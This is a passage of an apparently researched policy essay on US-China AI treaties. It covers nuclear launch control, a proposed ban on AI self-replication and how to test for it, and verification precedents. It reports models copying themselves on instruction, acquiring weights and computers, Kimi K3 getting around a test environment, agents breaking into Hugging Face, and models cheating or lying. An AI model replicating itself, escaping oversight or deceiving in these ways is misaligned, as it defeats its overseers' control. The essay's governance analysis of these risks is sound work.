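That principle, like Bessent's version of the Shenzhen understanding, does not define human control. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the two countries to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the same phrase to justify different amounts of autonomy, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. He would also forbid AI from attacking nuclear command systems on its own. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on those systems. Neither government has endorsed these proposals.

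A testable version of the launch rule might require two authorised people each to take a separate physical action before any launch order can take effect. Before acting, they would also have to see evidence of an attack, from at least one source that the AI did not produce or interpret.

The second part matters because of cases like Stanislav Petrov's. Petrov was a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a satellite warning system reported five incoming American missiles. He judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more. Ground radar later showed nothing. If the same software had processed both the satellite and the radar data, an officer in his position might have had no independent way to check the warning.

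Since no nuclear power would let a rival examine its command system, each country would have to use its own inspectors, from outside the chain of command. They would study the system's design, feed it false warnings during exercises, and check the logs for what the officers knew when they acted. A country would be in breach if an order could reach a weapon without both human actions, or if the officers had approved it based only on the AI's output. The two governments could exchange descriptions of their procedures, but neither could confirm that the other's description was true.

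This is a serious weakness, though perhaps less so here than elsewhere. A government has its own strong reasons not to let software start a nuclear war, so it gains little by cheating on the first part of the rule. The second part is harder, because a country that fears losing its weapons to a surprise attack wants to decide quickly.

### A ban on a behaviour or ability: self-replication

The second kind of ban restricts the system itself, which must not take the forbidden action even if its user asks. The essay on the OECD site gives the example of a model that refuses every request for help with a biological weapon. According to the essay, self-replication is easier to define than vaguer dangers such as "power-seeking", because copying involves identifiable actions. An AI that asks for more computing power might be seeking power or just trying to finish its work.

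The Call's version would forbid AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". This ban on an ability is probably too broad, because an agent that can administer a server can copy files, and a model is a set of files. A narrower rule would forbid developers to run or release a model that can, without a named person's approval, start a working copy of itself on a computer outside the developer's control.

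An AI safety institute could test a model for self-replication on a closed network containing imitations of the developer's servers, a bank and a company that rents out computers. The model would have to obtain its own weights and a second computer, start the copy, and keep it running after the testers had switched off the original. In some runs the testers would tell the model to do this, to measure its ability. In others they would give it an ordinary long task and see whether it made a copy unprompted. The evidence would be the network's logs and the copy itself. The model would fail if the copy still responded after the original was switched off.

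A model that never copies itself in the test may still be dangerous. If it makes no copies in 20 runs, the testers can be 95% confident only that its true rate of self-copying is below about 14%. To show that the rate is below 1%, they would need about 300 runs without a copy. Even then, a developer running 1,200 agents at once, as OpenAI was in July, could expect up to 12 of them to copy themselves under similar conditions.

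The essay therefore proposes that developers prove in advance that a system will not cross the line, as operators of nuclear plants must show that an accident is extremely unlikely. It argues that repeated testing is not enough, because attackers search deliberately for the rare prompt that gets past a model's defences. It also acknowledges that developers of current large language models "probably" cannot provide such proof, since nobody understands well enough how these models work. Regulators who applied this standard literally would have to stop the release of most frontier models. Some supporters would welcome that, but it is a much larger demand than a ban on one behaviour appears to be. A treaty that accepted statistical evidence would be weaker but far more likely to find signatories.

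The rule would also affect countries differently. OpenAI keeps its weights on its own servers, so a model would have to steal them to copy itself. China's leading developers publish the weights of many of their models, and an agent running one of these could download another copy. Chinese negotiators might reasonably distrust a rule that their companies' models would break more easily.

### Whether models have already crossed the line

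Researchers at Fudan University claimed in December 2024 that two openly available models had already crossed the red line of self-replication. They connected each model to software that let it run commands and told it to replicate itself. A model from Meta produced a working copy in five of ten trials, and one from Alibaba in nine. In March 2025 the group reported that 11 of 32 systems had replicated themselves, including some small enough to run on a personal computer.

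Critics pointed out that the models had been following instructions and already had access to their own weights, with no security to bypass. This resembles the last part of the test described above, without the difficult earlier parts.

The UK AI Security Institute later tested those parts separately. In 2025 it found that leading models could do many of them, such as renting a computer or taking weights from a poorly protected server, and were improving quickly. The models still struggled to pass the identity checks some services require and to set up lasting copies of themselves. The institute concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves in the real world.

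Both findings can be right, because they concern different red lines. The Fudan team showed that by the end of 2024 models could make working copies of themselves when told to, which crosses a line drawn at self-copying. The British tests of 2025 suggest that models had not crossed a line drawn at escaping, paying for their own computers and surviving attempts to remove them. The second line matters much more for safety, because a developer can delete a copy that never left its laboratory.

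The British findings are old by the standards of AI, and models have since become better at some of the steps needed for self-replication. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got around the restrictions of a test environment at the British institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The agents that broke into Hugging Face obtained login credentials and read private data, as Zheng Youde (2026) recounts in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作*. But breaking into a company is not the same as copying one's own weights onto its computers, and an agent that still depends on OpenAI's servers stops working when OpenAI switches the model off. Experts consulted by Google DeepMind in 2024 and cited by the campaign thought that models might be able to spread by themselves across the internet as early as late 2025, with a median forecast of 2027.

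This red line has some support within the Chinese government. China's official 2024 AI safety framework warned that future systems might obtain outside resources, replicate themselves and seek power. The 2025 version added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence. Chinese regulators and Western campaigners describe few other dangers in such similar terms.

### Liu Chong's objection

Liu Chong directs a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security. A few days after the September summit between Trump and Xi, he argued against starting from red lines. Liu thinks AI changes too quickly for anyone to draw a clear boundary between safe and dangerous that would stay valid. He proposes that the two countries build a system that adjusts their response as the risk changes.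 *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안* (2026), by Choi Heon-kyu, summarises the proposal from a report in the South China Morning Post.

This would require governments, companies and researchers to agree on how much autonomy is dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when a developer should slow or stop training. They would not have to share model weights or adopt the same industrial policy, and the arrangement should survive even if competition got worse. Liu also wants American companies to lead in disclosing risks, because so many of their best models are closed.

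His approach fits official Chinese policy. Zheng writes that the latest version of the safety framework grades risk by how people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it operates. Xi made a similar case at the World AI Conference in July, calling for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American research institute that favours a halt to superintelligence, reads such statements as a sign that China is willing to cooperate. They do show willingness, but not that China would accept the bans the Call's supporters want.

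Other Chinese experts are more open to bans. Li Yan, who heads CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, wrote in *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓* after the same summit that the two countries could draw red lines around high-risk behaviour. So Liu's argument may not be the think tank's position, let alone the government's.

A ban can stay the same while its test changes, so it doesn't have to depend on a fixed test score, which Liu rightly says would soon be out of date. A treaty could keep the rule "No model may start unapproved copies of itself" for decades while technical staff added new escape routes to the test every few months. The essay on the OECD's site describes a related process, in which officials start with clear cases on each side of a line and use case studies to narrow the grey area between them.

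Whoever updates a test can also make it easier to pass. Anthropic's rewording of its threshold for novel weapons shows how a technical clarification can have this effect. One solution would be to let a majority of the AI safety institutes make a test stricter but require unanimity to loosen it.

Liu's system also has thresholds. If the two governments agree on when a developer must stop training, they have agreed on a red line, even if several milder steps come before it. A ban settles more in advance, because states agree on the consequence before they know whose model will cross the line. Under a graded system, they may have to argue about the right level after an incident, when one of them has a company to protect.

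Graded levels still make sense for abilities that improve gradually and have good uses, such as finding flaws in software. Bans suit acts that hardly anyone needs to perform, such as delegating a nuclear launch to an AI and, probably, letting a model spread without permission.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a ban of this kind. It forbids states to develop, keep or use any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not the chemical appears on the treaty's lists. The lists mainly determine what states must declare and what inspectors look at. In 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned a former Russian spy with a Novichok nerve agent, which was not on the lists. The attack was illegal anyway, and the members added Novichok agents to the lists the following year, decades after Soviet chemists had developed them.

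The Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent organisation, the OPCW, with its own inspectors. Members had to declare their stocks and destroy them while the inspectors watched. By 2023 they had destroyed all the declared stocks, more than 72,000 tonnes. Inspectors also routinely visit civilian chemical plants that could be used to make weapons.

Verification under the Chemical Weapons Convention works well for the stocks that states declare. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, but investigators from the UN and the OPCW later found that its forces had used the nerve agent sarin in 2017. Britain blamed Russia for the Salisbury attack, which came six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stocks. Russia denied responsibility.

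Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects another of hiding weapons can demand a challenge inspection of any site in that member's territory at short notice, and the accused government has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources, and could expect a similar demand in return. If the inspectors found nothing, perhaps because somebody had moved the evidence, the accused would look innocent. A similar right in an AI treaty could go unused for the same reasons, especially since a model is much easier to move than a stockpile of chemical weapons.

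The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union, one of the three states that kept the treaty's official documents, secretly expanded its weapons programme after joining. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, deaths that Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Other governments learned the programme's true size mainly from defectors, the first of whom reached Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

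States spent years negotiating an inspection system for biological weapons, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would fail to catch violators and might expose the secrets of law-abiding companies and defence laboratories. Anthropic made a similar argument when it defended its redactions to METR's review.

A dangerous AI model is more like a biological weapon than a chemical stockpile. A small team can work on it in an ordinary building, the same research has peaceful uses, and one hidden copy can be used to make more. The Soviet case suggests that a ban on such a technology needs an independent way to find out what states are doing, such as inspections or protection for whistleblowers. In the meantime, existing bodies can help with definitions. According to the Global Call's organisers, the OPCW began a list in March 2026 of ways that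 AI could assist chemical weapons. A red line on that subject could start from this list.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

States have been meeting in Geneva since 2014 to discuss one of the Call's examples, weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a result. In 2019 they agreed on 11 non-binding guiding principles, but they still have no treaty more than 12 years after the first meeting.

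Part of the trouble was that governments disagreed about definitions, including how much human control is enough and whether a ban should cover existing systems such as the guns that defend ships against missiles. Most states were still ready to go further. In December 2024, 166 voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. Russia, India and the United States had resisted a binding treaty in the Geneva talks. Meanwhile, armies in Ukraine and elsewhere used increasingly autonomous drones, which gave them a reason to oppose a ban they might have accepted in 2014.

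Some developers have set their own red lines. The Call's organisers note that in early 2026 Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. More than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter asking their companies to keep the same limits. A company can set such limits without waiting for a consensus, but its government can then buy from a competitor.

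The organisers also cite the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 as proof that smaller states can make binding law without the great powers. Its supporters wrote it after leaving a stalled negotiation, and its members have since destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving because they feared a Russian attack.

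The same route would be less useful for AI, because many of the countries that joined the mine treaty had mines to destroy, but most countries have no frontier models. Without the United States and China, a ban on self-replication would apply to very few of the systems that might break it. A smaller group could still define self-replication and build a test for it, and the institutes in London and Tokyo could run the test on the Chinese models that anyone can download.

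## A draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence

The Global Call's organisers left governments to define the bans. Four researchers at MIRI, the American institute that favours a halt to superintelligence, have drafted one in full. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains 15 articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would stop anyone, anywhere, from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train more capable ones until the danger had passed, which might take decades.

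The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a system has this ability, so the articles restrict the steps that might lead to such a system. Any unauthorised training above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence.

### The limits on training and chips

The draft treaty bans training a new model with more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and may use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. A lower limit of 10^23 operations applies to further training of models that existed before the treaty, so that developers cannot avoid the ban by improving an old model.

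The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a limit that between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded by mid-2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Outside estimates put GPT-4, from 2023, at about 20 times the limit. GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations and would have been legal with approval. The threshold in the EU's AI Act is 10^25 operations, ten times the draft's limit, and it triggers duties instead of a ban.

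Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses. They set the limits low because nobody can predict how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods will produce more capable models with the same compute.

The training limits would mean little if developers could train on hidden chips, so owners would have 120 days to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared, monitored facility. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) The 16-chip threshold follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s, working at half their top speed in a low-precision format, perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate, the largest legal undeclared cluster would reach the approval threshold of 10^22 operations in 7.3 days, but would take two years to reach the ban at 10^24 and six years to repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3.

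### Getting more from the same compute

A cap on compute does not stop progress by itself, because better data and algorithms would keep improving models under any cap (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*).

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over four years and so fall outside the ban. The limit on unmonitored chips would have to shrink just as fast, from 16 to about five after one year and to less than one after three. By then inspectors would have to worry about powerful home computers. A single invention can also reduce the compute needed suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven, equivalent to about two years of progress at the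 estimated rate.

The draft therefore restricts research as well. The restrictions cover training methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways to spread training over many small clusters, and more efficient chips. A division of the treaty's technical body would decide which of this research to forbid and which to allow under monitoring. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the forbidden research. Research on particular uses of AI, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

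These articles are the most intrusive and probably the hardest to enforce. Scher and colleagues reply that few people can do this work. They estimate that the leading developers have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so governments could interview the important researchers and track where they work. This monitoring might expose a large project, but Scher and colleagues accept that a few people with ordinary hardware could pursue a new approach to AI and would be much harder to notice.

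AI can now also do some of the research, which makes the problem worse than it was when Scher and colleagues wrote the draft in August 2025. At that time, they thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. By November 2026, OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High in self-improvement, and METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had doubled the pace of research. A developer could obey the training limits and still set thousands of copies of an existing model to look for better algorithms. The draft forbids this research, but its monitoring is mainly designed to detect training. Scher and colleagues anticipated this and warned that a later treaty would also have to control how people use models, with more invasive checks. A government that wanted to adopt the draft now would first have to write much of the section on controlling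 use.

### Two governments with a veto

An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its only members at first, would run the coalition and act only when both agreed. A technical body under the Council would track chips, review training runs and update the limits. The body's director-general could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it, and either government could veto it sooner.

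Taiwan produces most of the world's advanced AI chips, and China claims Taiwan as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without joining the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

The Council reflects who has power over AI, but as a result neither leading country could be held to the treaty against its will. A challenge inspection needs the Council's consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accused government has no right to refuse one. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a council of 15 states that could order an inspection by majority vote. That would bind the United States and China more tightly, which is also a reason to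 expect them to reject it.

When the Council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. The draft also authorises "protective actions", which include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Any member can take such action on its own if it has credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence, even in a country that has not joined the treaty. The action must be proportionate and, except in emergencies, a last resort, and the Council reviews it afterwards.

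Members could still attack a country that left the treaty and then resumed dangerous work. Before leaving, a country would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these exit terms go beyond any precedent they could readily find.

Enforcement like this could start a war. The threat of force is meant to make its use unnecessary, and clear rules are meant to make abuse less likely. Members would also promise not to treat a justified strike as a provocation, but countries outside the treaty would not be bound by that promise.

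The precedents they cite are not very reassuring. They include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998, all against countries without nuclear weapons. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006 and kept its weapons despite sanctions. The two countries best placed to build superintelligence are both nuclear powers, so the threat of force is least credible against the countries the treaty most needs to restrain.

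A state could also strike a data centre by mistake. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that no longer existed. From outside, a data centre training an illegal model may look much like one serving customers, and a review after the strike would come too late to save the people inside.

### Why stop before the danger is clear

Scher and colleagues accept all this because they think letting development continue would be worse. Developers do not know how to make an AI reliably pursue the goals people intend, a problem called alignment. Users can trick current models into giving forbidden answers, and models sometimes cheat on tasks or lie despite developers' efforts to prevent it. If developers cannot solve these easier problems, they are unlikely to solve the harder ones before somebody builds superintelligence.

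A halt would give more time for safety research. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would provide about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause by the two countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would provide a couple of years. Some developers hope that a short pause would be enough because AI could do the safety research itself. Scher and colleagues think this might work but would be a gamble, since early systems may not be skilled or trustworthy enough.

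The argument against waiting is that the warning may come too late. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so a developer may discover a dangerous one only once the model exists. Waiting also allows chips to spread and gives governments time to build secret data centres.

The events of 2026 partly support this. OpenAI took a week from the start of the Hugging Face attack to recognise the agents as its own. But in August, before releasing Astra, it warned that the model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. This left time for extra protections, although there might be no such warning if a model were trying to escape human control.

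The value of a halt depends on how likely the worst outcome is. In a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues argue that no government would tolerate a 10% risk of this kind elsewhere. They are right, but the survey estimates are opinions about something that has never happened. Someone who put the chance at one in 10,000 could reasonably decide that the halt's drawbacks outweighed its benefits.

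The halt would have major drawbacks, as its proponents admit. People would forgo benefits from better AI, and industry and financial markets would suffer. The draft allows exceptions for medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but not for a better general-purpose model that might help in many fields.

The United States would also give up its technological lead. American companies would keep their existing models, but China would gain a veto over when they could build better ones. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has called staying ahead the best defence against AI attacks.

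Inspections could leak developers' secrets. A developer that wanted to train a medium-sized model would have to show inspectors its code and data, and the technical body would have to pass everything it learned to the US and Chinese governments. A French company, for example, would reveal its methods to the governments of its two strongest competitors.

Finally, governments could abuse their powers to monitor data centres and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that a race creates a greater danger of tyranny, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This is a good answer if superintelligence is near, but if it is decades away, the treaty would create these powers long before they were needed.

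### Strict oversight instead of a halt

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a less drastic, conditional treaty that would let development continue under supervision. Above a compute threshold, auditors would examine the model, the developer's protection against theft and the way the company is run. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if it found the risk unacceptable.

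This would preserve more of the benefits of AI and not require a ban on research. It also builds on existing institutes, although their present network has no such power and was founded without China. An American president would have to let foreign officials help decide whether a company in California could continue a training run. That is a large concession, but a smaller one than agreeing to stop the run altogether.

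The conditional treaty depends much more on testing, which Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge is immature. Nobody can anticipate every dangerous ability, and the British institute has said its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

The effect of a conditional treaty then depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. If the institutes must show that a model is dangerous, developers will continue in every doubtful case. The treaty will in effect halt development if developers must instead prove that a model is safe, because they probably cannot yet do so.

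Experts also disagree about where supervision should begin. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals with thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range.

### A jointly run laboratory

Several proposals in that review would let only one international laboratory build the most powerful models. One proposal sets the limit for everyone else at 10^23 operations, and another sets it at 10^24. National companies could work below the limit, and the laboratory would study safety as well as build models. If this arrangement worked, rival developers would no longer have to choose between caution and keeping up.

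Supporters often compare this idea to CERN, the particle physics laboratory that 12 European states founded in 1954. CERN does no military work and publishes its results. Its members could share easily because nobody expected its discoveries to bring a military or commercial advantage. A laboratory with the world's most capable AI model would have to protect it from theft, and its members would argue about who could use it and for what.

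ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, may be a better guide, because the United States and China are both members and have kept working on it together through years of worsening relations. But the reactor is not due to begin research until 2034, well over a decade later than its founders planned. Countries might tolerate such delays in a technology that nobody can yet sell, but they would be less patient if they had closed profitable AI programmes to join a similar project.

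Finke adds that the laboratory could become powerful relative to any of its member states. He also considers making the project a condition for ending a halt, and points out that if a particular country had to join, it could prolong the halt for everyone else by staying out. Scher and colleagues also want a jointly monitored project, but only after researchers have made progress on alignment. This order seems better, since putting all the developers in one laboratory would not teach them how to control what they built.

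### How a halt would end

Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the halt when alignment researchers have years of proven success, experts agree that their methods work, and governments have strong controls on misuse. The draft treaty's articles do not include these conditions. The treaty has no end date, and the Council can change it only by consensus, so either the United States or China could refuse to lift the halt even after the other thought AI was safe.

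Finke examined eight comparable agreements or pairs of agreements, on subjects from warships to the ozone layer, and found that none specifies the conditions under which it has done its job and should end. He then rated seven ways to relax or end a limit on AI by four criteria. He ranks accuracy first, meaning that the condition for relaxing or ending the limit tracks whether the danger has actually been dealt with. Sovereignty comes second, meaning that states remain free to change their minds.

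| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None written in | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
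| Conditions to be specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and he rates the precedent for having no condition as low in his text but medium in his table. Still, the table shows the basic difficulty that the conditions easiest to check are poor guides to safety. For example, a calm period under the halt would be weak evidence about what would happen after it ended. Someone who wanted the halt to continue could also cause incidents on purpose.

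Preparedness, which includes safety research and society's ability to cope, is the only condition that Finke rates as highly accurate. It is also hard to write into a treaty. Suppose the parties agreed to relax the limit once a model could resist determined attempts to extract harmful answers. In one trial Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours on a protected system, and no one got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the public was allowed to try, several people succeeded within five days. Parties relying on the first result would have relaxed the limit too early.

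He therefore recommends a halt of five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions. If the parties had not agreed on them by then, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. A country could leave on four months' notice, which is roughly how long it took to build the fastest-completed frontier data centre.

A five-year limit favors those who want to resume development, because extending the halt requires agreement, whereas the MIRI draft favors those who want to continue the halt. A government that doubts the danger would probably accept a five-year halt more readily, but developers would also know when to have their chips and plans ready.

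### The strategic arms treaties

Finke considers the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) perhaps the closest precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1991 after nine years of intermittent negotiation. It limited each side to 6,000 nuclear warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers, so each had to give up more than 4,000 warheads. The two sides told each other where their weapons were, shared the data that missiles transmitted during test flights, and carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years.

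START ran for 15 years from 1994. Its successor, New START, took effect in February 2011 and lowered the limits to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Both countries met these limits by the 2018 deadline. They also exchanged data twice a year and sent each other more than 25,000 notifications about their forces.

Each treaty let a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests, on six months' notice under START and three under New START. Neither country used these clauses, but New START still broke down. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2021 the two governments extended the treaty for five years, the most it allowed, two days before it would have lapsed. In February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation, although the treaty had no provision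 for suspension. Vladimir Putin offered in September 2025 to keep to the limits for another year, but New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without legally binding limits.

New START's expiry makes fixed terms look less attractive. Finke rates the precedent for them as high, but the treaty ended while its parties were on opposite sides of a war. A five-year halt on AI could likewise expire during a crisis over Taiwan.

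The arms treaties show that two rivals can give up weapons they already have and let each other's officers count the rest, but they had advantages that an AI treaty would lack. Nine years of negotiation would be a very long time for AI, which changes within months. Cheating also mattered less in the arms treaties, because a country that secretly kept 50 extra warheads would have gained little against an opponent with thousands. If Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, a single successful breakout (a dash past the treaty's limits) could be decisive.

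### Whether anyone would sign

In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a call to ban superintelligence until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. Governments have not adopted such a ban. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for their treaty did not exist, and did so again in the conference version published in July 2026.

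They reply that leaders would act if they understood the risk, and that a text should be ready when they do. This has some historical support. States adopted the convention on reporting nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl, partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on the subject the year before. But that convention only required governments to send warnings. A treaty that shut down the most advanced work of some of the world's most valuable companies would need a much greater shock or a much longer negotiation.

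Scher and colleagues therefore sketch a gradual route, which they present as one possible path, not a recommendation. In the first stage, the two leaders would issue a joint declaration that included a promise not to be the first to use AI to attack power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. In the second, their governments would set up secure communication lines, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems, and give notice before large training runs. In the third, they would negotiate the limits and test ways to check them. The treaty would take effect in the fourth stage. The last two stages are for solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence.

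The incident channel agreed in September 2026 belongs to the second of these stages, though the two governments have yet to make the first-stage declaration. Advance notice of large training runs would be a sensible next step even for people who reject the halt, because it would make a rival's sudden progress less alarming. It would also give away fairly little, since a notice need not reveal how a model works. The two governments would have to discuss stopping in the third stage, but even a decade of notices would not oblige either of them to begin it.

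## How compliance with an AI treaty could be checked

A government notified of a rival's large training runs would still want to know whether the list was complete. Most ideas for checking this come from nuclear inspection, which has been practiced for nearly 70 years. Nuclear inspectors can account closely for the material a country declares, but they have had much more trouble finding what it hides. AI inspectors would also have trouble finding hidden activity, probably more than nuclear inspectors have had.

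### The Baruch Plan

The first American proposal for controlling atomic energy tried to avoid depending on inspectors. In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, endorsed a plan by advisers under David Lilienthal for an international Atomic Development Authority, which would own the world's fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb. According to a history by the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American nuclear weapons plant, the advisers considered inspection and policing poor methods of control. Under their plan, only the Authority could lawfully run a plant that made fissile material, so anyone who found a national one would know at once that it was illegal. A single international AI laboratory would have the same advantage if national ones were banned.

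Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, presented the plan to the UN on 14 June 1946 and added penalties that no country could veto. Five days later, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban nuclear weapons first and only then discuss how to enforce the ban. The United States refused to give up its bombs before controls existed, and the Soviet Union refused to give up its veto. At the end of the year, ten of the 12 members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

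Better inspection clauses would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes papers from Stalin's archive showing that in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection. A scientific adviser had warned the month before that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. But Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. A government can endorse inspection in public while racing to catch up, so a Chinese or American promise to accept AI inspectors would mean little until the inspectors had started work.

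### How inspectors account for plutonium

States eventually settled for a narrower bargain. They founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Under it, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards (accounting and inspections) on all their nuclear material. A French adviser at the 1940s talks recalled in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) that the Soviet Union had proposed something very similar in 1947.

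Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five countries that already had nuclear weapons kept them, and the IAEA inspects only the facilities they offer. An AI treaty would need to require inspections of the two strongest powers above all. The strategic arms treaties are a better precedent for that, but they relied on counting missiles, which are much easier to see than a training run.

IAEA inspectors check a plant's books much as an auditor checks a warehouse. For each period they calculate:

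material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

In nuclear material accounting, the difference between the recorded and measured stock is zero if every measurement is exact and nobody has taken anything. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines the loss that matters, a "significant quantity", as the amount of material at which the agency cannot rule out that somebody could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

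The IAEA's "significant quantity" of nuclear material is more than the minimum needed for a bomb. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money. Its figure therefore partly reflects how much inspection governments are willing to fund.

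The time allowed for detecting a loss of nuclear material depends on how quickly someone could turn it into bomb parts. The IAEA's glossary estimates that this would take seven to ten days for plutonium metal and one to three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, if all other preparations were complete. An earlier edition sets a goal of detecting a sudden loss within one month for separated plutonium and three months for spent fuel. These goals apply in countries where the agency has not ruled out hidden nuclear activity. Even if inspectors met them, a well-prepared state could turn stolen metal into bomb parts before a monthly check found it missing.

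Slow theft is also hard to detect at large plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Accounting alone would therefore miss small weekly thefts, so inspectors also use seals, cameras and unannounced visits.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq and cannot see in Iran

Accounting of this kind covers only what a state declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run an extensive secret weapons programme. Annual IAEA inspections had missed almost all of it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol* adds that some of the work took place in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited.

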